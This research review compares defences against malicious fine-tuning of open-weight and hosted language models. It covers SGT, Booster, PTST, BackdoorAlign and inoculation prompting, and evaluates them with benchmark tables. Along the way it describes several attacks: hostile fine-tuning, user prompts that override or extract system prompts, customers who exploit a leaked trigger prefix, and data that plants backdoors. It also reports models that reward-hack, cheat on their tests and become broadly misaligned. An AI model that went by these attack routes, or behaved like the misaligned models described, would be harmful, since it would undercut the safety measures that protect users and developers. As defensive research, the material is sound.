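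Researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for control signals. One part of the network receives a list of features describing the next stretch of text, and the part that writes the text can read those signals but cannot change them. The model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable models steered through their prompts or internal activations. This threat model assumes that the attacker controls the text but does not change the weights. Someone who downloads the model can also set the control signals or retrain the network that reads them.

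### How SGT trains the trigger into the model

An open-weight model needs protection that works without a fixed prompt, because its publisher can't make anyone use one. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this case. The publisher applies the method before release, and an attacker then fine-tunes the model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers.

SGT's trigger is a single vector rather than a string. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. SGT inserts one additional embedding, $\phi$, which need not match that of any token in the vocabulary.

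In the first stage, the researchers freeze the model's parameters, $\theta_0$, and adjust only the trigger, $\phi$. They train it to make a standard refusal as likely as possible after $\phi \Vert E(u)$, the embeddings $E(u)$ of a harmful prompt $u$ with the trigger inserted. A second term in the loss keeps the output stable when they add a little random noise to $\phi$, so that the trigger does not depend on exact values.

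The second stage uses two copies of the model. The frozen copy, or teacher, reads each harmful prompt with the trigger. The copy for release, or student, reads it without the trigger and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal states. A model processes text in layers, and if $h^{\ell}$ denotes the state at layer $\ell$ of $L$, the alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|h^{\ell}_{\theta}(E(u))-h^{\ell}_{\theta_0}(\phi \Vert E(u))\right\|_2^2\right].$$

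The loss is zero when the student's states match the teacher's at every layer. The student should then refuse as the teacher does, without a trigger in its input. Meta's context distillation for Llama 2-Chat was similar but copied answers instead of internal states.

A student that learned only from this loss might start treating every prompt as a reason to refuse. For harmless prompts, the researchers therefore train it on normal answers and add a repulsion term. Let $d(v)$ be the average squared distance, over all layers, between the student's state on a harmless prompt $v$ and the teacher's state on the same prompt with the trigger. The repulsion term is

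$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{1}{d(v)+\varepsilon}\right)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the penalty is about 2.4 when the distance is 0.1 and about 0.1 when the distance is 10. It pushes harmless prompts away from the refusing states when they come close, and has little effect once they are far apart.

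The full loss for the second stage adds the ordinary loss on harmless answers to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}$, each with a weight of 0.01. Shin and colleagues did not report results for a version without the repulsion term, or how often the finished model refuses harmless questions, so it is unknown whether the term prevents over-refusal.

### SGT under malicious fine-tuning

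The main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained as a chat assistant. The researchers trained SGT on 5,000 examples and then attacked the model by fine-tuning all its parameters on harmful data. They tested it on 500 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. GPT-5.1 rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each one safe or unsafe.

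The most relevant rival defences here are Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal states, so that the refusals can withstand later changes. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and penalises the model for learning from it.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 score before attack | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps | Unsafe by Llama Guard, 500 steps |
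|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.090 | 3.394 | 3.638 | 3.750 | 48.2% |
| None, chat version of the model | 1.568 | 1.750 | 2.890 | 3.580 | 45.4% |
| Vaccine | 1.110 | 2.598 | 3.306 | 3.816 | 51.8% |
| Booster | 1.216 | 1.238 | 1.852 | 3.258 | 43.0% |
| SGT | 1.034 | 1.070 | 1.556 | 3.080 | 37.8% |

SGT delays the loss of safety but does not prevent it. It had the lowest score at every point. After 100 steps it had lost almost no safety, and after 300 it was still much safer than the undefended model. Its score almost doubled over the next 200 steps.

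The delay is long compared with no defence but short compared with Booster. If Booster's score rose steadily between 300 and 500 steps, it reached SGT's final value of 3.080 at about step 475, so SGT gave the publisher about 25 steps more than Booster did. But SGT is much faster to apply. Shin and colleagues report a training time of 17.0 hours for Booster, less than that for SGT, and 2.2 hours for Vaccine.

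On prompts from AEGIS, an Nvidia safety dataset, SGT scored 1.374, 2.245 and 2.729 after the same numbers of steps. The ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B, with no special defence, scored 2.877 after 500 steps, so by then SGT had only a small advantage over normal safety training.

The researchers varied several of SGT's settings and measured the share of unsafe answers on BeaverTails. After 500 steps, every alternative gave a lower share (24.4% to 30.4%) than the default (37.8%). The researchers evidently did not choose the default to flatter this result, and a better-tuned version might remain effective somewhat longer. But every experiment used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

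SGT also did well on other models, but the two judges' results sometimes conflicted. On Llama-3.1-8B, 100 steps of malicious training brought the GPT-5.1 score to 2.212 with SGT, 3.204 with Booster and 4.000 without a defence. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, the score after 100 steps was 1.394 with SGT and 3.226 without a defence, but Llama Guard classified 34.0% of the SGT model's answers as unsafe, only slightly fewer than the 37.6% for the undefended model.

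The two Mistral results can both be accurate only if GPT-5.1 rated the flagged answers as mild. With an overall average of 1.394, the flagged answers can have averaged at most about 2.2. SGT may have made the answers less useful to an attacker without making the model refuse, or one of the judges may have misjudged them. The Qwen result is more reliable because both judges agree.

### Why the trigger might leave a lasting effect

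Shin and colleagues believe that SGT works because it moves harmful prompts into a region of the model's internal states where refusals already occur. They call the resulting resistance "geometric inertia". As evidence, they compared the states before and after malicious fine-tuning with a similarity measure on which 1 means no change in overall structure. SGT scored 0.88, Vaccine 0.61 and Booster 0.09.

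These figures do not fit the explanation well. Booster's internal states changed far more than Vaccine's, but Booster kept the model much safer on BeaverTails at every stage of the attack. Stable internal states may contribute to SGT's resistance, but a defence can evidently resist an attack for some time without them.

A comparison of different versions of SGT gives more direct evidence. The table shows the share of BeaverTails answers that Llama Guard considered unsafe:

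| Version | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorAlign variant with a token trigger | 10.6% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Match the states of random safe answers | 1.0% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Match only the last layer | 1.6% | 19.6% | 40.2% |
| Full SGT | 0.0% | 8.4% | 37.8% |

Learning the vector and matching every layer both helped, most clearly after 300 steps. By 500 steps, matching every layer was only 2.4 points better than matching just the last one. The BackdoorAlign variant did worst after 100 and 300 steps, but this is weak evidence about the original method, which was not designed for open-weight models.

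### The adaptive attack, jailbreaks and loss of ability

An attacker who knows how SGT works could try to use the same method against it. Shin and colleagues simulated this attack by learning a malicious vector that makes the model begin its answers with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while training it to imitate the vector's effect.

After 100 steps of this attack, SGT scored 1.040 on BeaverTails and 1.113 on AEGIS, lower than any rival defence. But SGT scored higher, at 1.070 and 1.374, after 100 steps of the plain attack. The adaptive attack was therefore the weaker of the two against SGT, and a real attacker would use the plain one. The adaptive attack was effective against Booster on BeaverTails, where it raised the score from 1.238 to 3.148. The researchers reported no adaptive results beyond 100 steps, although SGT loses most of its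 protection later.

They also tested SGT with 25 kinds of jailbreak from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard classified 8.0% of SGT's answers as unsafe, compared with 27.3% for Booster and 47.9% for the chat version of Qwen3-8B. The paper labels the results for individual jailbreaks as percentages, but they match the overall averages only if read as counts out of 60. Read that way, SGT gave no unsafe answers to many of the jailbreaks but 40 out of 60 to "evil confidant", which, judging by its name, presumably asks the model to play a villain.

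SGT slightly reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 77.4% to 74.5% with no worked examples and from 78.6% to 77.7% with five. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 32.2% to 31.2% with no examples and from 39.0% to 36.0% with five. Booster matched SGT on MMLU with no examples and did slightly better with five, but it did worse on OpenBookQA in both cases.

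Further fine-tuning on the training questions of the two tests recovered part of the loss, raising MMLU accuracy without examples to 75.7% and OpenBookQA accuracy with five examples to 38.4%. The researchers did not report how safe the model was after this extra training, which is an important omission because harmless data can also weaken refusals.

### What a longer attack would do

Shin and colleagues say in their limitations section that attackers and defenders typically work with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, but their own attacks used at most 500. The main results therefore stop below the range they consider realistic, at a point where SGT's score was rising quickly.

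Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how similar defences hold up when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster but not SGT, to four open-weight chat models, among them Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates.

All 72 attacks on defended models left them more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended Llama 3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end. The VAA defence kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but Zephyr with VAA was already much less capable before the attack.

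Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that the publisher has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. A defence that protects the model only near its released parameters will fail once training has moved them far enough. SGT also has no mechanism for holding the parameters in place after release, and in its own results harmfulness already rises steeply by step 500. It seems unlikely to withstand an attack several times as long, though nobody has yet published that test.

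## What happens when users change, remove or learn the prompt

Nearly all the results for Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) and BackdoorAlign come from tests in which the intended text came before the user's message. Whether it stays there depends on what the user controls. Li and colleagues sort attackers by their access to training. Some can add to the data, some can edit the parameters, some distribute adapters (small sets of extra parameters that other people merge into a model), and some can only upload data to a provider and observe the outputs. Their survey leaves out attacks that change only the prompt, which matter most for these two defences. The table below therefore orders users from those who control very little to those who control everything.

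| What the user controls | Example | PTST | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message | A pupil who types questions to a school's maths tutor | The safety prompt stays in place | The secret prefix stays in place |
| The system prompt too | A developer who builds an app on a provider's model | The developer can leave out the safety prompt | The provider can still put the prefix before the developer's text |
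| The training data, with knowledge of the added text | A hostile customer of a fine-tuning service | The customer can train the model to comply under the safety prompt | The customer can train the model to comply after the prefix |
| The weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nobody can enforce the safety prompt | Nobody can enforce the prefix |

### Users who control only the message

In this case, the owner's template reaches the model unchanged, as both defences require, but a user can still write something that contradicts the safety prompt. PTST then depends on which instruction the model follows. Developers intend it to be the system prompt. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) cites OpenAI's published rules, which put developers' messages above users'. It also reviews evidence that models often ignore this order and respond more readily to claims of authority or expertise made in ordinary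 language.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow a system prompt when users try to make them break its rules. In one test, the system prompt set the rules of a simple security task or children's game. Another test came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which the system prompt contained a secret access code and players tried to extract the code or gain access without it. The score for this test also counts whether the model accepts the correct code.

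| Model | Kept to the rules | Secret-code test |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after further training | 83.2% | 78.5% |

DeepSeek R1's weak result may be due to its template, which puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without a token to mark it. The model therefore has little to distinguish the system prompt from the rest of the text.

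Models can also fail to follow a system prompt that nobody contradicts. Mu and colleagues gave five models a game prompt with between 1 and 20 additional rules, and every model's pass rate approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected averaged 5.1 rules. If an owner adds a long safety prompt to a long list of task instructions, the model may therefore follow both less reliably.

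Fine-tuning can improve or worsen how well a model follows its system prompt. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 151,000 examples chosen to improve this skill. Its score on the rules test rose from 54.9% to 78.7%. But on a test that filled the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, its score fell from 61.9% to 29.2%. A second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, raised that score to 81.0%. An owner who uses PTST would have to recheck how well the model follows its system prompt after fine-tuning, because the original model's score may no longer apply.

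An operator can also strengthen the system prompt without more training. Mu and colleagues tried a method called classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. In its basic form, it scores each possible next token $x$ as

$$\log p(x \mid u) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(x \mid s,u) - \log p(x \mid u)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ the user's message. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger value gives the system prompt more influence. At its best setting, the method raised Llama's score on the rules test from 54.9% to 64.0%. It requires two predictions for every token, and Mu and colleagues did not try it with a safety prompt on a model whose refusals had weakened.

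All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), covers 32 model configurations and 2,323 conflicts. Its three authors work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. They followed the user in 69.6% of cases when a tool, such as an email reader, returned text that contradicted the user. Combined scores for individual configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

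McCauley and colleagues also tested stricter system prompts, which told the model to ignore attempts to override them. These helped some models but not others, so a provider cannot assume that firmer wording will make a safety prompt harder to override.

Some small open-weight models usually follow the user when the user's message conflicts with the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in JSON. One instruction went in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then the two were swapped. Every model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, models followed the system prompt anywhere from 10% of the time, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%, for the best model.

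To find out whether the system prompt carried any special authority, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message. They calculated

$$\text{authority of the system prompt} = C - D,$$

where $C$ is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system prompt, and $D$ is the corresponding share when both instructions were in the user's message. The result was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, but −0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting an instruction in Llama's system prompt made the model less likely to follow it. The effect was stronger in larger Gemma 4 models, though the researchers compared only three sizes.

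A simple classifier could nevertheless predict from Llama's internal states which instruction it would follow. The classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for one given only the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions. Adding a vector to those states during generation raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts. An operator with access to the weights could try something similar to reinforce a safety prompt, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only format and style and leave open whether the result extends to safety.

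The same gap limits what these measurements imply for PTST. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.9% on rules and 10% on format, so adherence depends heavily on the kind of instruction. A safety prompt also reinforces behaviour that the model's original training already favours. A user who wants a harmful answer has to overcome both the prompt and the trained refusals, whereas training creates no comparable preference for prose over JSON. These scores may therefore exaggerate how easily a user can cancel a safety prompt, although fine-tuning weakens the refusals that support it.

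BackdoorAlign is less vulnerable to contradiction, because its random prefix states no instruction that a user could dispute. In the main experiment, the system prompt after the prefix included the directive "always execute users' instructions", yet the attack success rate (ASR) was only 3.64%. However, the safety examples contained the same directive, so the model had been trained to refuse with it present.

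### Users who also write the system prompt

A developer who reaches a model through a programming interface usually writes the system prompt. PTST gives way at this point unless the provider adds a safety prompt of its own, because the developer can simply leave it out. Lyu and colleagues did not allow for such a user, but their experiments show the effect. They took the Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned on school maths with the plain chat template and tested it on DirectHarm4 with five different templates:

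| Text around the request | ASR, original model | ASR, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tokens and Meta's safety prompt (PTST) | 0.00% | 1.08% |
| Chat tokens only | 2.75% | 11.00% |
| Chat tokens and Alpaca's system prompt | 4.75% | 20.50% |
| "Question" and "Answer" labels, no chat tokens | 11.75% | 34.08% |
| Alpaca's wording, no chat tokens | 16.25% | 33.50% |

Without the safety prompt, the fine-tuned model answered about ten times as many harmful requests. It answered even more when Alpaca's harmless system prompt replaced the safety prompt. The last two rows apply only to someone who controls the whole template, since a hosted chat service normally adds the chat tokens itself. They also show that some of the danger existed before fine-tuning. The original model answered 16.25% of the requests in Alpaca's wording without chat tokens, more than the fine-tuned model did in the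 plain chat template.

The ASR also depends on the choice of test requests. On AdvBench, the more general set of harmful instructions, the fine-tuned model's ASR was 0.00% with the safety prompt, 0.26% without it and at most 3.53% in any of the templates. On the 100 requests that begin like maths problems, the ASR was 5% with the safety prompt, 22% without it and 52% with Alpaca's system prompt.

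An honest developer also has a reason to remove the safety prompt, because it lowered the fine-tuned model's maths accuracy by more than three points. A developer who tests only maths accuracy could remove it to improve the product and not notice the loss of safety.

Removing the prompt increased ASR on DirectHarm4 by amounts ranging from less than 2 percentage points for Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical conversations to 58 for Mistral 7B fine-tuned on maths. Alpaca's system prompt had made Llama 2 less safe, but it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR to 6.75%, compared with 22.75% with no system prompt.

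Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can help protect a model when the safety prompt is removed or changed. When Lyu and colleagues mixed such examples into the maths data, Llama 2's ASR on DirectHarm4 stayed low, at 0.25% without the safety prompt and 3.50% with Alpaca's prompt. The protection was much weaker against the requests that begin like maths problems, with rates of 14% and 28% respectively. An owner who expects developers to change the system prompt would do better to add safety examples than to rely on PTST alone.

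The system prompt may matter much less before fine-tuning. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) tested models with different system prompts without retraining them. Llama 2 answered one of 50 harmful requests with no system prompt, and none with its default prompt or any of three prompts written to encourage harmful answers. Mistral 7B varied more, answering 64% with no system prompt, about 57% with its default safety prompt and 90% with the most effective hostile prompt. The original Llama 2 hardly relied on a safety prompt to refuse, so the dependence that Lyu and colleagues measured in their fine-tuned version was largely a result of the fine-tuning.

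BackdoorAlign can still work when a developer writes the system prompt, because the provider adds the secret prefix before that prompt. Wang and colleagues did not report what happens when the developer's system prompt at inference differs from the one in the training data. A very different prompt might weaken the association between the prefix and refusals.

Wang and colleagues did measure what happens when the prefix itself is missing, as it would be if the provider made a mistake or someone obtained the weights. They used the Llama 2 model trained on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples:

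| Defence in training | Prefix at inference | Answers without a refusal phrase, out of 275 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorAlign | Yes | 10 | 3.64% |
| BackdoorAlign | No | 72 | 26.18% |
| Plain safety examples | No | 96 | 34.91% |
| None | No | 261 | 94.91% |

Without the prefix, the model kept about three quarters of the reduction in ASR. If the prefix worked only as a switch, removing it would have returned ASR to near 95%. The 11 examples must therefore have taught the model to refuse more generally, as well as in response to the prefix. The model was also somewhat safer without the prefix than the one trained on plain safety examples, although a difference of 24 answers in a single training run could be partly due to chance.

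Comparing the 11.00% for PTST without its safety prompt with the 26.18% for BackdoorAlign without its prefix would be meaningless, even though both come from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, because the training data and test requests differed. Lyu and colleagues trained on harmless maths problems, whereas Wang and colleagues trained mostly on harmful examples. The PTST test used 400 requests from four categories that fine-tuned models handle badly, and the BackdoorAlign test used 275 requests from 11 categories.

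The two groups also counted different answers. Lyu and colleagues counted only those that GPT-4 rated most harmful, while Wang and colleagues counted any that lacked a refusal phrase. Wang and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "Hello!", so a harmful answer that began with that greeting would count as a refusal.

### Customers who learn the trigger

Knowing BackdoorAlign's prefix does not help someone who can only send messages, because the prefix makes refusals more likely. This is a clear advantage over the magic tokens described earlier, one of which unlocks harmful answers. The danger comes from a customer who knows the prefix and can also upload training data.

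Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly to prevent this, since a customer might guess a meaningful prefix. In terms of the training loss, a customer who put the prefix $t$ before every harmful example would turn the objective into

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid t \Vert s_i, u_i; \theta + \Delta\theta) \; - \sum_{i=N+1}^{M} \log p(a_i \mid t \Vert s_i, u_i; \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

The first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the provider's safety examples. If $t$ is in both, the model can no longer use the prefix to determine when to refuse. The 11 refusals would have to counteract the 100 harmful answers directly, much as safety examples without a prefix do.

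Wang and colleagues described this risk but reported no experiment on it. The 34.91% ASR they measured with plain safety examples gives a rough idea of what to expect. They also tested Meta's public safety prompt as the trigger, but that test did not cover this risk because the simulated customer had not put the prompt in the harmful data.

A user could not realistically guess a random prefix. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 150-token prefix has about $10^{676}$ possibilities. Even a 10-token prefix has about $10^{45}$, so a provider needs far fewer than 150 tokens to prevent guessing.

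A leak is much more likely. The model reads the prefix in every conversation, and models sometimes repeat text they have been given. Mu and colleagues used 651 system prompts from two public collections of prompts extracted from custom assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store. In their secret-code test, even the best model failed about one case in seven, though some failures did not reveal the code. Wang and colleagues did not train the model to produce the prefix, but they did not test whether users could extract it.

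A provider could greatly reduce the harm from a leak by generating a new prefix for each training job after the customer has uploaded the data, because the customer could not have included that prefix in the upload. The method does not seem to depend on one particular string, since Wang and colleagues tried five at each length. If a customer later fine-tunes the same model again, the provider could use a new prefix and new safety examples for that round. It could also search the upload for old prefixes, which is much easier than recognising harmful content. Wang and colleagues used the same prefix in most of their experiments and printed it in their paper, so a provider would have to generate its own anyway.

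PTST has no equivalent remedy, because customers can include similar safety prompts in their training data. They may do so innocently, by training with the prompt they plan to use later. Rewording the prompt at inference does not fully restore safety. A provider could remove system prompts from the uploaded data before training, but that would also remove task instructions the customer may need.

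### What a fine-tuning service can enforce

On a commercial service, the customer who fine-tunes a model has more control over it than the public does. In the OpenAI data format that Wang and colleagues reproduced in 2024, each training example contains a system message, a user message and an answer, and the customer supplies all three. The customer's app can also send its own system message when it calls the finished model, while members of the public who use the app normally control only the user message. PTST can therefore help an honest customer protect the app from the public, but it does little to protect the provider from a dishonest customer.

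Gong and colleagues assume that users of closed models cannot change a preset system prompt. The assumption is realistic for a finished chatbot, but for developers it holds only if the provider adds text that they can neither see nor replace, as BackdoorAlign requires.

Such a hidden layer is technically simple. The service has to combine the separate messages into one string before the model reads them, and it can add a prefix at that stage. Wang and colleagues showed that the principle works on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. As customers of OpenAI's service, they put the prefix at the start of the system message themselves and greatly reduced the model's ASR. Their test does not show that any provider has adopted the method. A provider would have to store the right prefix for each customer's model and add it every time, since the model would lose much of its protection without it.

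OpenAI has less opportunity to use BackdoorAlign as it winds down its fine-tuning service. Adding a random prefix alone would not protect the models that customers have already trained, because a prefix had almost no effect on a model that had not trained with it. OpenAI could still add a safety prompt at inference. How much that helped would depend on whether the customer had used similar wording in training, and customers might object if the added text changed how their apps behaved.

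### People who hold the weights

Someone who downloads a model can run it with any template, so a defence can't rely on a particular prompt being used. In the five-template test of Llama 2 described above, the two highest ASRs, around 34%, came from templates without chat tokens, which normally only someone running the model themselves can choose. A BackdoorAlign model would run without its prefix unless the new owner added it. Inoculation prompting has the reverse weakness, because a prompt that the new owner adds can bring back the behaviour that training was meant to suppress.

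A hostile owner would probably fine-tune the model rather than change its prompt. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, changing the system prompt never raised Llama 2's attack success rate above its original 2%, while fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it to about 91%. The publisher can act only before release, for example by building a trigger's effect into the weights, as SGT does. SGT delayed harmful fine-tuning but did not stop it.

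A well-meaning owner can use PTST because they hold the weights. For example, a school that downloads Llama and runs its own maths tutor chooses both the training prompt and the test prompt. Its pupils control only the message, provided that the school never gives them direct access to the model.

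## Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training and leaving the request out afterwards

Inoculation prompting and Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) both use one prompt for fine-tuning and another when the model runs. PTST keeps the training prompt neutral and adds a safety prompt afterwards. In inoculation prompting, the developer explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leaves the request out after training. The method suits data whose answers have a known fault, such as code that cheats on its tests. If the request already accounts for the fault, training on the data puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the request.

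Two groups published the idea in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied how far the method limits the side effects of fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on whether a model still learns the useful skill from flawed data. In a joint announcement, also titled *Inoculation prompting*, the groups explain that they discovered each other's work late and agreed to share a name and a release date.

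### Learning the capitals without the Spanish

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths questions from GSM8K, with answers in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. The researchers then put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question, without changing the answers. Tested without that prompt, the resulting model tended to answer in capitalised English, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers.

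The request changes the fine-tuning loss because the model now predicts each answer with the request in front of the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model answers English questions in Spanish 0.1% of the time, but 95% of the time when the system prompt says the model always speaks Spanish. If the choice of language is a single decision with probability $p$, it adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, which is 6.9 without the request and 0.05 with it. The push towards Spanish in each training step is proportional to $1-p$, which falls from 0.999 to 0.05. The request does not make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

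Tan and colleagues measured the result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after one epoch on 2,000 examples. The table gives the share of answers that showed only one of the two habits, under two test prompts:

| Training prompt | English capitals, "You are a helpful assistant." | Spanish without capitals, same prompt | English capitals, with "Be concise." added | Spanish without capitals, with "Be concise." added |
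|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model with the neutral training prompt has low figures because it usually showed both habits at once. Asking for capitals worked almost perfectly. Asking for Spanish was less reliable, since two extra words in the test prompt more than doubled the share of answers in capitalised English. GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish after the same treatment, but it also used capitals less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

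The method also works when only some examples have the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, and it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added a request for Spanish to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data can cause broad misbehaviour. They trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also became more likely to promote anti-human views. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with many other kinds of data.

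Tan and colleagues induced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 with three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. The third contained harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar datasets without the insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes did not cause emergent misalignment. The researchers asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They counted scores below 50 as misaligned and repeated each fine-tuning run three times.

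A single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the share of misaligned answers for all three datasets. It also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where fine-tuning had caused less misalignment in the first place. Its success on the odd-tastes dataset is surprising, because those answers are not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on them still shifts the model away from its usual helpful character, as if the answers came from someone with bad intentions.

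Models trained with the request still learned the narrow behaviour. Without the prompt, they wrote insecure code, took shortcuts on tasks like those in the reward-hacking data and stated unpopular tastes. Keeping the narrow behaviour is useful if the developer wants it without its side effects. A developer who wanted secure code would have gained little from a prompt that mentions only malice.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured how much inoculation reduced a trait that the data taught directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on manipulative and cruel answers, and a judge scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most extreme answers gave a score of 91.7, and inoculation reduced this to 31.6. With milder data, inoculation reduced the score from 34.3 to 2.0.

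More realistic data may be harder to inoculate against. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of realistic reward hacks that causes deeper misalignment than the standard ones. None of the first prompts tried on that dataset cleanly reduced the misalignment.

### Hidden triggers and traits passed through numbers

Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against a backdoor. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions when the trigger was present and normal answers otherwise.

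The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did little to prevent this. A longer version, which told the model to be malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" and harmless otherwise, was very effective. The researchers added it to every example, so they needed to know that the data had a backdoor and roughly what it did, but not what the trigger was or which examples contained it. A fine-tuning provider would seldom know that much about a customer's upload. Tan and colleagues also did not test how the prompt affects data without a backdoor.

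Another experiment tested subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers. A second copy, fine-tuned on the numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with about 10% before. Using system prompts about loving owls during fine-tuning prevented the increase.

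A prompt about hating owls also prevented the effect, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues infer that the numbers make the word "owl" more prominent for the model rather than teaching it a preference as such. They consider these results preliminary.

### Code that games its tests, and three other faults

Wichers and colleagues put the request in the user's message, because early tests with the system message had cost the models more of the useful skill. They studied four kinds of flawed data, usually with at least five training runs for each result:

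| Fault in the training answers | Model | Request in training | Result when tested without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Qwen 2 7B base | Write code that works only on that test | More correct code and less cheating |
| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Score those reviews higher | Recovery of most of the lost accuracy, with the best request |
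| Agreement with the user's answer to a maths problem | Gemma 2B Instruct | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, and usually a small loss on the maths task |
| Insulting but persuasive replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment and slightly more persuasive replies |

The coding data are an example of how a model can learn something useful from bad answers. In one problem, the model must write a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and the visible test is that 10 should return 2. The training answer returns 2 for every number. Wichers and colleagues ran the trained model's code on the visible test and two hidden ones, and counted it as cheating if it passed only the visible one.

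With two of the four requests, the model solved more problems correctly after fine-tuning than before, even when every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. That explanation fits a base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant and has much to learn about both. Mixtral Instruct, which already had that training, improved only slightly.

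Unrelated instructions gave much weaker protection. Wichers and colleagues tried four with the coding data, including "Do not write any code in C#" and a request to use only lowercase letters. Unrelated instructions also did poorly with the other three datasets. Such instructions still make the training prompt different from the test prompt, so that difference alone cannot explain why inoculation works.

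### The direct comparison with PTST

Wichers and colleagues implemented PTST by fine-tuning with a neutral prompt and adding an instruction at test time, such as "Output a general solution to the problem." For consistency, they put the instruction in the user's message, whereas Lyu and colleagues had used the system prompt.

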